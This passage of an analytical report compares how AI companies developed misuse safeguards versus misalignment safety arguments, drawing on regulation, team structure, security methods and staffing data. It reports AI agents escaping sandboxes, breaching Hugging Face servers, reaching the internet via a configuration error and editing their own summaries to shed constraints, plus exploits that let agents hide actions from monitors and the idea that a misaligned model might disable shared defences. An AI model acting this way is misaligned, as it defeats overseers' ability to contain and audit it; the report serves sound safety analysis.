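The dates make it unlikely that these rules produced the first serious biological safeguards. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to model capabilities in September 2023, a month before Biden's order. The company described its constitutional classifiers early in 2025 and relied on biological safeguards when it released Opus 4 that May. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, and neither the Code of Practice nor SB 53 was final. No American or European rule in the table required the classifiers.

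Preparing for regulation might explain why companies developed misuse arguments first, if they expected officials to enforce the rules on misuse and loss of control differently. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025, and companies had seen drafts of the Code that covered both risks. If they had simply been preparing for the Code, they should have worked on both kinds of argument. What happened in June 2026 suggests that expecting different enforcement would have been reasonable.

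There is better evidence that rule-makers borrowed from companies. Biden's order called for results from tests that companies had already done. The Code and SB 53 require developers to write frameworks much like those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published, and let them choose many of the thresholds. Anthropic worked closely with the American government for weeks as officials developed the approach in the June 2026 order. Delaney and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies would want to develop safety evaluations themselves to shape the ones regulators used. Such influence could be harmless, since a company knows its own technology, but it could also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass.

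This kind of borrowing would favour misuse without anyone intending it. Officials need something they can specify and check, and companies had more of that to offer on cyber and biological capabilities than on misalignment. Regulation would then have widened misuse's existing lead. In the earlier example with invented figures, some of the extra effort that misuse received would itself be a result of difficulty.

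Measurability doesn't explain all of the official choices, however. Biden's order, the Code and SB 53 all covered loss of control before anyone had a good way to measure it. Governments also seem to respond to frightening events. The White House accord added alignment after a summer of incidents rather than a breakthrough in testing, and the narrow focus of the June order was probably partly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed people two months earlier.

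The June export controls are the best example of official pressure directly changing a safeguard. They come close to the kind of event that Finkelstein used to study vaccines, because they suddenly raised the value of cyber safeguards and had nothing to do with alignment. The response was also similar, in that it extended methods Anthropic already had. Besides the classifier, the company promised round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a new programme through which researchers could submit them. But the case can't be used to estimate how much of the gap is due to regulation, because the gap already existed and the hacking incidents changed incentives on the misalignment side within weeks.

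Putting loss of control into law has so far had less visible effect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept it alongside its own policy. He took this as a sign that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic published its pilot sabotage report a month after SB 53 became law, but its staff had been working on it for about six months, so the work began before the law was in place. The law may still have encouraged later reports.

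The newer rules will eventually make the incentive explanation easier to test. Companies that signed the European Code have had to address both kinds of risk since 2025, and large developers covered by SB 53 have had to since January 2026. If regulators enforce the rules equally seriously for both kinds of risk and misalignment arguments still lag after several years, a lack of legal demand will be a poor explanation. It is too early to draw that conclusion. Companies can meet many of the requirements by describing a process, even if that process produces weak evidence, and the only action in the table that took a model off the market concerned misuse.

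The White House accord may provide an early test, because its signatories agreed to let an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work as intended. The auditor can test a biological classifier by hiring a red team and counting how often it gets past the classifier. To assess alignment, the auditor will first have to decide what to measure, and the companies have agreed only to meet and develop standards.

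## Who owns the work, and what security engineering already knew

An auditor testing a company's controls needs to know who runs them. Safety arguments often include a promise that if a protection fails, staff will notice and respond in time. A company can make that promise honestly only if someone knows which protections are running, where their alerts go and who has the authority to act. By 2025, Anthropic had a team responsible for knowing this about misuse protections. For misalignment, the company had to collect the same kind of information from across the organisation.

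### A service to run and a subject to study

Anthropic's safeguards team works much like the trust-and-safety department of a large website. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the models, and asks outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test the policy for weak points. It also runs classifiers on live conversations. When one flags a conversation, the company can steer or stop the model's answer, warn the user or close the account. The team also looks for patterns across many accounts and monitors hacker forums.

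The team also tests models and tools before launch. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before the launch, it built new ways to detect this and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. The people who found the problem could also fix it themselves, and they had a launch date to meet.

Job notices describe the same kind of work. In 2025 Anthropic advertised for an engineer to help build and run automated analysis of cyber harm across all its products. A 2026 notice on the jobs site Teal, *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, described a more experimental post, but the prototypes were meant to feed into the live safeguards eventually, with engineers ready to take them over.

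Alignment teams have usually worked as research groups. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the safeguards team tests policies, while research teams investigate possible future risks and publish some of their findings on blogs. OpenAI also publishes what it describes as informal updates on its Alignment Research Blog. A group like this chooses a question, runs experiments and writes them up. The results may be important even if they don't describe the product customers are currently using. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's safeguards team, said in an online discussion that many findings from small models don't hold for large ones, so much of that research is not very useful for the most capable models.

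The division was never strict. Part of a misuse argument concerns how dangerous the model is without safeguards, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied whether models could design biological weapons or run large cyberattacks. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes that team as part of the policy and research organisations. After releasing its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic also set up a Safeguards Research Team to develop monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, working closely with the staff who build the deployment infrastructure. Ownership by a product organisation could therefore explain why the safeguards matured early, but it explains less about the research on dangerous capabilities.

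### Finding out who would notice

The pilot sabotage risk report is the best-documented example of how much work it takes to write a safety argument about protections that have no single owner. Anthropic's researchers had practised on imaginary future models, for which they could assume that a monitor existed and that somebody read its alerts. For Claude Opus 4, they had to find out whether these things were true by asking hundreds of people. Bowman said this took more of the team's time than arguing about the threat models did.

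Suppose an AI coding agent copies an unusual file to another server at three in the morning. The security team may have a record of the copy but not know that the agent made it. The team that runs the agent may have the transcript but not look at it until Monday. An alignment researcher would see the significance at once but may have access to neither. Everyone has done their own job properly, but nobody can say how long the company would take to respond.

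The untracked problem with file permissions, which affected several pathways, was of this sort. Permissions determine who or what can read or change a file, and companies were managing them decades before anyone worried about misaligned models. Bowman thought such discoveries were a good reason for other developers to attempt a report, because the work showed which improvements would strengthen the argument most. One such improvement was an interpretability method (a way of reading a model's internal activity) that the company had not been prioritising.

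The searching required no breakthrough in alignment. Anthropic could have assigned someone to keep this information up to date years earlier, and the first report would have taken less time. One possible reason it didn't, which Bowman and colleagues mentioned, is that the company's scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs, had so far come into force mainly for high-stakes misuse. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its rules required working biological safeguards but no equivalent protection against sabotage.

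Still, the search was long partly because of the problem itself. Misuse through an API comes by one route, which a classifier can monitor. A model that works inside the company can misbehave wherever it has access, so an argument about sabotage needs facts from security, research, infrastructure and several other departments. A permanent owner would have had fewer people to ask, but still many.

Giving a safeguard an owner doesn't guarantee that anyone knows whether it is running, either. Anthropic published its description of the safeguards team in August 2025, three months into the period when its biological classifiers were off for contractors. The team was evidently responsible for the classifiers but lacked accurate information about where they applied.

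OpenAI had similar gaps in its monitoring for misalignment. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began its review in July. OpenAI has since started monitoring every such run of its strongest models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the Hugging Face incident also began without monitoring, during internal cybersecurity tests in which the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The agents escaped their isolated environment, used a software package manager as a message board, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

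By the end of October, OpenAI's arrangements for misalignment looked much more like those of a safeguards team. In September, the company had urged developers to set up alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause a training run before it does harm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model in training that exploited a configuration error to reach the internet that month. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

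OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a form of sign-off. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may look at the decision.

OpenAI built much of this within about four months of a public embarrassment. That fits the incentive explanation well, since alignment did not get easier over the summer of 2026. But OpenAI moved this fast only on detecting and responding to misconduct. When it replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the monitors' designers already knew what that incident looked like, so the replay is little evidence of how well the monitors would detect new kinds of misconduct.

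### Methods that misuse work inherited

People building safeguards against misuse could borrow methods from older fields. Social networks had long compared uploaded images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known child abuse material, and banks had long watched for accounts whose behaviour suddenly changed. Anthropic uses both methods. For misalignment, no comparable library of known sabotage exists, and normal behaviour is hard to define when a company replaces its models every few months.

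Security teams also had *threat models* that sorted attackers by skill, money and access. Clymer and colleagues' safety case, for example, covers a novice with less than $30,000. In its report on AI agents used inside four companies, METR adapted the idea to treat the AI itself as the possible attacker. It borrowed the categories of means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation to assess what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the attempts could get past the safeguards.

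Means and opportunity carry over fairly well from security engineering to misalignment, but motive is harder to apply. A bank can assume that somebody wants to rob it, so it only has to ask whether they would succeed. People disagree about whether a model has a motive to cause harm, and most of the evidence comes from the model's own behavior. A cautious developer can assume it does, treat the model like a dishonest employee, and rely on permissions and logs. But employees are also restrained by fear of dismissal or prison, and nobody knows whether anything similar restrains a model.

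*Red-teaming* transfers well when the target is the containment. Government specialists had already shown that ordinary security skills could be useful against AI products. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time.

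METR and Redwood Research used similar skills when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, treating the company's own agents as the imagined attackers. Each sent one researcher for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

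OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. This makes sense because the models may be better at it than people are, but it relies on the same models the environment is meant to contain. A model with the goal of escaping could conceal its best route, so the company learns less from a failed attempt than from a successful one.

Evaluation awareness complicates tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to tests of whether its developer can contain it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still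 tended to do better in real use.

A flawed test may be good enough to show that one model behaves better than another, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often the better model will misbehave, which a ranking doesn't provide.

*Bug bounties* appeal to AI companies for the same reason they appeal to software companies, which is that the company pays only for results. Anthropic runs private bounties for flaws in its models and its security through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance security researchers. A company could also reward examples of a model deceiving its user, and some would be informative. But freelancers see only the public product, while much of the worry about sabotage concerns use inside the company. They would also struggle to prove their claims. Anyone can check whether a jailbreak produced detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but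 the behavior in one odd transcript may never recur, and it may reflect a mistake rather than a bad aim.

*Layered defence* means that an attacker who gets through one protection meets another. Alignment researchers have adopted the idea enthusiastically. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compares it to the bumpers in a bowling alley, and proposes many largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model early enough to correct it. The word "independent" is carrying a lot of weight. Let $c$ be the chance that a single cause defeats all $n$ layers together, and $q$ the chance that each layer fails by itself otherwise. The chance that everything fails is

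$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^n.$$

With invented figures of $c = 0.02$ and $q = 0.08$, each layer fails about one time in ten. Three independent layers with that failure rate would all fail together about one time in a thousand. With the common cause, three layers fail together 2.05% of the time, and adding a fourth only reduces this to 2.00%.

A single fault can disable several defences against misuse too. One internal flag at Anthropic switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological conversations. That was an accident, but a misaligned model with access to the company's code might look for such a flag. Monitors built from similar models may also share its blind spots. This is the most serious way in which layered defence fails to carry over to misalignment, because the opponent can try to cause the failure that the layers were designed to prevent.

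Of all security practices, incident response has carried over best. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a response familiar to any security team. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. In September it also created a procedure through which any employee can flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask the company to disclose it.

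The method is harder to apply to one of the first cases OpenAI disclosed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of summary editing. Investigators rely on records, and the model was writing some of them. Human intruders tamper with records too, so a remedy already existed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommended keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

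The last step of incident response is harder to borrow from security engineering. After a break-in, a security team removes the intruder and changes the passwords, but the cause of a case of misalignment may lie in the model's weights. If retraining stops the behaviour in tests, the company still has to work out whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the tests.

Misuse work also inherited a trained workforce. Anthropic's safeguards team draws on people from enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, who could all have learned their skills elsewhere. Many of them could also build monitoring and sandboxes for misalignment, but no older industry trained people to judge whether a model is hiding a goal.

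Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants are a partial exception, and people making either kind of AI safety argument could learn from them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in the alignment community's attempts to do this, and offers a case study on deceptive alignment and dangerous weapons capabilities. This expertise was equally available to both sides, so it does not help explain why misuse arguments matured first.

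### The argument over Anthropic's hiring

In 2025, people on an online forum argued about how much safeguards work helps with misalignment. Orr, who had recently moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, advertised for machine-learning specialists in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, with no specific safety experience required. Orr described the job as hard because beneficial and risky content are difficult to tell apart, especially in cybersecurity.

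One commenter replied that most people who could do this work could do something better, such as reducing misalignment risk. The commenter thought that misuse through an API posed less risk than misalignment and was much closer to a solution, or at least a cheap one, and that better safeguards at Anthropic would probably not spread to other companies, while its alignment research might.

Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important but disagreed about the spread of safeguards. While at Google DeepMind, Orr had been "meaningfully influenced" by what Anthropic did. Orr also said that Anthropic planned to keep publishing the research behind its safeguards.

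Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the work could help with misalignment, either through its methods or through policy and politics. The commenter found it reasonable to think that this benefit might be substantial, even comparable to that of working on Anthropic's alignment science team, particularly for someone who deliberately aimed for it. But the commenter still thought that people who cared mainly about misalignment should choose the alignment team by default.

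OpenAI's monitoring system, as Diario TI describes it, is some evidence that methods transfer. Probes that need little compute scan a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewer model. An investigating agent can then read the full history, and in sensitive settings another automated check compares the transcript with network records before alerting a person. Anthropic's 2026 misuse classifiers have a similar design, with a low-compute probe in front of a stronger classifier.

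The design carried over without the list of things to look for. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that its probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

### A rival to difficulty, or a form of it

If companies had given both problems equal people and money from the same year, the staff working on misuse would still have started with decades of methods from banks, software companies and social networks, and would probably have finished first for that reason. So inherited expertise belongs with the difficulty explanation, since a problem is easier when somebody has already solved one like it. Fraud is like misuse in that both involve an outsider trying to get something from a service that its owner doesn't want to give.

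The expertise exists only because those older industries had money to lose, so it is itself a product of incentives. But those were other companies' incentives in earlier decades. The incentive explanation concerns the pressures on AI developers, and this history doesn't show that those pressures caused the gap. It does suggest that this part of the difficulty is temporary. A head start should matter less as alignment researchers develop their own methods, whereas the trouble caused by models that can recognise tests may grow.

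A better objection is that much of what security engineering already knew applied to misalignment as well as misuse. Permissions, tamper-proof logs and on-call staff work without anyone knowing a model's goals. Yet companies applied them thoroughly to misalignment only after applying them to misuse. Difficulty is a poor explanation for that delay. Unclear ownership is a better one, and so is the possibility that companies did not yet need these protections because their models were too weak to do much harm on their own.

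The inherited know-how therefore has to be divided. In the earlier example with invented figures, it gave misuse a 1.5-fold advantage. Suppose a factor of 1.25 came from methods that fail when the model is the suspect, and a factor of 1.2 from methods that would have worked but that nobody had applied. Then

$$\frac{\ln 2 + \ln 1.25}{\ln 6} \approx 0.51,$$

so difficulty accounts for 51% of the gap, between the 39% and 61% that came from assigning all the know-how to one side or the other.

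The relative weight of difficulty and incentives is unknown, but it must depend on which misalignment argument a company wants to make. A company arguing that it would catch a misbehaving model can use most of what security engineers know, and the slow start of that kind of argument looks largely organisational. Very little of that knowledge helps a company argue that its model would not try to misbehave.

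## What staffing, funding and publication records show

Most of the safety research that companies have published leans towards alignment, and their figures on staff and computing power rarely separate alignment work from misuse work. The incentive explanation implies that companies gave misuse more people, money and computing power than misalignment, and probably published more about it too. That extra effort may well exist, but it is hard to find evidence of it.

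### Eighty papers from three companies

Besides analysing incentives, Delaney and colleagues counted the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a large preprint server for papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers, put each into the category that fit it best, and used a language model to check their choices.

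Human feedback accounted for 31 papers, interpretability for 19, robustness for 10 and safety evaluations for 9. Of the other 11, three were about power-seeking, three about honesty, two about designs that would make a model safe from the start, two about "unlearning" (deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks) and one about model organisms. The survey found no papers on controlling a model that might be misaligned.

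Delaney and colleagues did not divide the papers between misuse and misalignment, so comparing the two requires regrouping their categories. Robustness and unlearning, the categories closest to misuse, have 12 papers, or 15% of the total. Adding safety evaluations, which in this survey meant tests for dangerous capabilities, brings misuse to 21 papers, or 26%, and leaves 59 that lean towards alignment.

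That overstates alignment's lead, because companies can also use human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Without the 31 papers on human feedback, alignment still leads by 28 to 21. Misuse leads only if interpretability papers are excluded too. There is some reason to exclude them, because interpretability research eventually helped with misuse as well, through the probes in Anthropic's 2026 misuse classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

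| How to sort the 80 papers | Misuse | Misalignment | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, unlearning and evaluations against everything else | 21 | 59 | 0 |
| The same, without human feedback | 21 | 28 | 31 |
| Also without evaluations | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Without human feedback or interpretability | 21 | 9 | 50 |
| Without human feedback, interpretability or evaluations | 12 | 9 | 59 |

The count of 28 to 21 is probably the fairest, because Delaney and colleagues describe interpretability as a way to understand a model's beliefs and reasoning, which matters more for misalignment. But seven papers is a small lead, especially when a brief experiment and a major project each count as one paper. If these ratios measured effort in the earlier model, which used invented figures, misalignment would be anywhere from 1.7 to 11 times as difficult as misuse, depending on the row.

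The survey's scope favours alignment. Delaney and colleagues left out research on repairing problems in systems already in use, on making models harder to steal, and on using AI to strengthen defences elsewhere, for example against cyberattacks. All of this relates more to misuse than to misalignment, and much of a safeguards team's work is repairing problems in live systems.

The period also ended ten months before Anthropic first released a model that it said needed biological safeguards, so the count can't show how companies behaved once their releases depended on safeguards. It does cover the years just before that release. If the later arguments grew out of years of greater effort on misuse, misuse research would have had to build up a lead in those years, but the published papers show no sign of one unless at least half of them are removed.

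### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), the largest available comparison of companies with universities, does not find the lean towards misuse that commercial pressure should have produced in company research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With help from one of OpenAI's models, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of these as being about safety or reliability, of which 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

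They found that company research was increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation, while research on bias now came only from universities. For most of the analysis, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a company with one author out of twenty received one-twentieth of the credit.

This is evidence against a simple incentive explanation, but it is an imperfect test because the research categories mix work on misuse with work on misalignment. Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the training that follows a model's initial training, including learning from human or AI feedback. That would include teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, which is a safeguard against misuse. Testing and evaluation can also concern either misuse or misalignment.

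Strauss and colleagues think business incentives increasingly shape companies' research. They think companies neglect harm from the ordinary commercial use of AI, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with such high-stakes subjects, a category that also included misinformation and copyright. On their account, commercial pressure leads companies to publish more about alignment, but the incentive explanation of the gap works only if that pressure favours research on misuse.

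Although these companies' published research was mostly about alignment, Strauss and colleagues observed that their occasional risk disclosures were almost exclusively about malicious use. Anthropic, for example, had reported people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Such disclosures are closer to safety arguments than most research papers are. The count also left out system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. A company could therefore have a growing body of written evidence about misuse that appeared in neither survey.

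Strauss and colleagues complained that the abuses Anthropic reported had not led to a proportionate amount of research on safeguards for deployed models. That seems harsh, because Anthropic had described its constitutional classifiers early in 2025. But they were looking for neglected problems and thought defences against misuse were among them, which counts against the view that misuse research was already ahead.

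Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the collection Delaney and colleagues had assembled, so the two surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A more recent count, ending in 2025, covers 378 blog posts and papers on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author used a language model to classify each title as safety-related or not. The safety share fell at Anthropic and rose slightly at the other two companies, but the count did not separate misuse from misalignment. It also missed posts found only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so it probably undercounted alignment work.

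### Work that nobody publishes

Researchers have a reason to keep defensive work private. A paper explaining which rewordings get past a classifier would also teach people how to get past it, while a paper on how a network represents the idea of a bridge gives an attacker little help. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but that some robustness research is safer kept private.

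They gave other reasons that apply to both kinds of work. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a company may not want to share it with competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues add that companies may avoid publicising findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators.

Much safeguards work would go unpublished even if secrecy and embarrassment were no concern. An engineer who spends a week reducing false alarms from a biology classifier has improved the company's defences, but few journals would publish the result. Anthropic's research page also underrepresents this work. It lists teams for alignment, interpretability, economic research, societal impacts and the Frontier Red Team, but mentions the safeguards team only as a partner of one of them. Anyone counting research from that page will therefore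 find alignment work more easily, although the Frontier Red Team's research on biological and cyber risks would count towards misuse.

It doesn't take much unpublished work to reverse the result. Suppose alignment researchers publish one paper for each unit of effort, and misuse researchers publish $p$ papers. With 21 published papers on misuse and 28 on alignment, the ratio of effort is

$$\frac{E_u}{E_a} = \frac{21}{28\,p}.$$

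Misuse would have had twice the effort that alignment had if $p$ were 0.375, meaning that people working on misuse published a little over a third as often as those working on alignment. That is easy to believe of a team whose main job is to run a service. If human feedback counts as alignment, the comparison becomes 21 to 59, and misuse researchers would have to publish less than a fifth as often for misuse to have had twice the effort, which is harder to believe but not absurd.

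The published papers are better evidence about research than about total effort. They make it unlikely that companies ignored alignment, but companies may still have put much more engineering effort into misuse.

### Who counts as safety staff

Headcounts should include the engineers whom publication counts miss. One volunteer estimate, posted online in September 2025, put the number of full-time technical AI safety staff at about 600 worldwide, up from about 300 in 2022. It included 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. The author used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then visited their websites. Where a company published no staff list, the author could estimate its team sizes from its research agenda and publications.

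Six months later, a much larger estimate appeared in a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to say how many of their employees focused on making AI safe, so Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. The column's reprint in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the total as 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted 119 of the 373 at Anthropic.

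The volunteer's estimate included only 85 people at the first three of those companies. Some of the difference must be growth over the six months, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. The volunteer looked for teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone who might be doing safety work, including fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". It also counted people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Many of them would not appear in a list of alignment researchers.

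The two estimates for Anthropic differ by 79 people, and neither separates a safeguards team from an alignment team, so either misuse or alignment could have had more staff. If all 40 people in the smaller estimate worked on alignment and everyone else Glass.ai found worked on misuse, misuse would have had almost twice the staff. But if most of the other 79 were alignment researchers whom the volunteer had missed, alignment would have had more.

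The volunteer list sorts organisations by subject, and five groups labelled "AI security" had 21 of the 645 people in its full table. But each organisation gets only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and the 50 at UK AISI count as evaluators, although UK AISI tests both safeguards and alignment. The list also has some errors. One organisation appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the centre had about 18 technical staff working on safety, not the 10 listed.

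Anthropic told Olson that Glass.ai's figure was materially too low because safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought their figures were too low, but none of the companies offered better ones. Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because an engineer who builds a logging system may help catch fraudsters, misaligned agents and ordinary bugs, and there is no natural way to divide that engineer's salary among them. But a company that wanted to show how much effort each risk received could at least publish the size of its safeguards and alignment teams.

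Even accurate headcounts would measure effort only roughly. According to Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution for Claude, a document about the model's values that later proved useful in alignment training. A headcount would count that person the same as a fellow on a short contract.

### Job listings and transfers

A company's hiring reveals something about its priorities. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the roles that leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. The sales share had grown greatly at both companies over the previous year.

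This is consistent with companies being under strong commercial pressure, but it doesn't show which kind of safety work benefits. The published categories do not separate safeguards from alignment, and a safeguards job might be listed under research, engineering or policy. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that listings show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. A team with 20 vacancies may be large or may not exist yet, and one listing can lead to ten hires or none.

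Their method could still provide the missing comparison. They read individual listings and found 21 roles at OpenAI connected with designing its own chips, and somebody could count safeguards and alignment roles in the same way. If archived listings went back to 2023, the count might also show whether hiring for misuse rose before or after companies began to depend on safeguards.

The most direct evidence so far about relative staffing is two transfers of staff at Anthropic. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5, the company moved people to cyber safeguards and said it had doubled the number working on them, but it didn't say how many that was. During the training delay, it moved more than 100 people to projects including alignment. Both transfers fit the idea that effort follows pressure, but outsiders can't tell which was larger.

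### Six per cent of research computing

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announced a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI.

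Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work. The 6% covers all safety work and isn't split between misuse and misalignment. The examples don't include classifiers against misuse, but Anthropic may still have counted them.

Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. This rule probably undercounts alignment work more than misuse work, since training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully advances both safety and capability, while a classifier for nerve-agent recipes does nothing for a model's general abilities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some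 safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The figures also cover only one week, which is a very small sample, and that week came about two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A larger problem is that the figure covers only research and development. It leaves out the computing power that classifiers use to screen customers' conversations, which counts as part of serving customers. If a hypothetical company used half its computing power for research and half to serve customers, devoting 6% of the research half to safety would take 3% of the total. Classifiers like Anthropic's 2026 version, which add about 1% to the computation needed to serve customers, would take another 0.5%. The 2025 version added 23.7%, so running it on every conversation would have taken about 12% of the total, four times as much as all the safety research.

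On those assumptions, preventing misuse would have taken far more computing power than work on misalignment with the older classifiers, and quite possibly less with the newer ones. The drop would have come from engineers finding a more efficient way to do the job, not from the company caring less about misuse. A fall in computing power can therefore be a sign that earlier work succeeded.

### The promise of 20%

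In 2023 OpenAI made a much larger commitment to work on misalignment when it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left the company.

This 20% promise is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing in a particular week. How much computing it amounts to also depends on when one measures the total, since a fifth of what a fast-growing company owns on the day of the announcement may be a small fraction of what it owns two years later.

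The promise counts against the view that companies never meant to put serious resources into misalignment, but the team's short life fits it fairly well. A supporter of the incentive explanation could say that the computing power was worth more in products, and a supporter of the difficulty explanation could reply that a company has little reason to keep funding a team that doesn't know how to solve its problem. Deciding between them would require knowing how much computing power the team asked for, how much it received and what it would have done with the rest.

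### Company accounts and outside grants

Company accounts have not helped so far. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, and The Indian Express reports that the draft did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. It did say that the returns on safety investment were unclear and that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. This is consistent with the view that safety work needs a commercial justification, though lawyers also use a prospectus to list everything that could disappoint investors.

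The draft put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in 2025 at $7.33 billion. The company's spending on computing for safety can't be calculated as 6% of that, or about $440 million, because the $7.33 billion includes the cost of serving customers and the 6% describes research in one week of the following year. Mowshowitz, who read the public version of the prospectus in October, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company by playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the lack of a spending figure doesn't imply that the amount was small.

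Grants from charities and governments could in principle provide a useful contrast, since these funders don't sell AI models. Nonprofits often depend on grants, so their staff numbers roughly show where some of this money goes. The volunteer list from 2025 had 31 people at METR and 10 at Redwood Research, which both work largely on risks from models acting against their developers' wishes. Together they had about twice as many people as all five groups labelled AI security. This suggests that outside funders leaned towards misalignment, as one would expect if companies were already covering misuse for commercial reasons.

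But this comparison is also biased, because a total for "AI safety grants" would leave out much of the money that protects people against misuse. A programme to screen orders of synthetic DNA, for example, would make it harder to misuse an AI model to create a virus, but its funder would probably call it biosecurity. Cyber defence has its own budgets too.

Outside funders may also choose subjects because companies neglect them. Delaney and colleagues, who wanted to help funders avoid duplicating company research, named model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting AI systems as subjects that might progress slowly without outside support. A charity that followed this advice would spend more on misalignment even if it considered misuse equally serious and difficult. Its grants would then reflect gaps in company research as much as its own view of the problem.

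### Effort on research and effort on assurance

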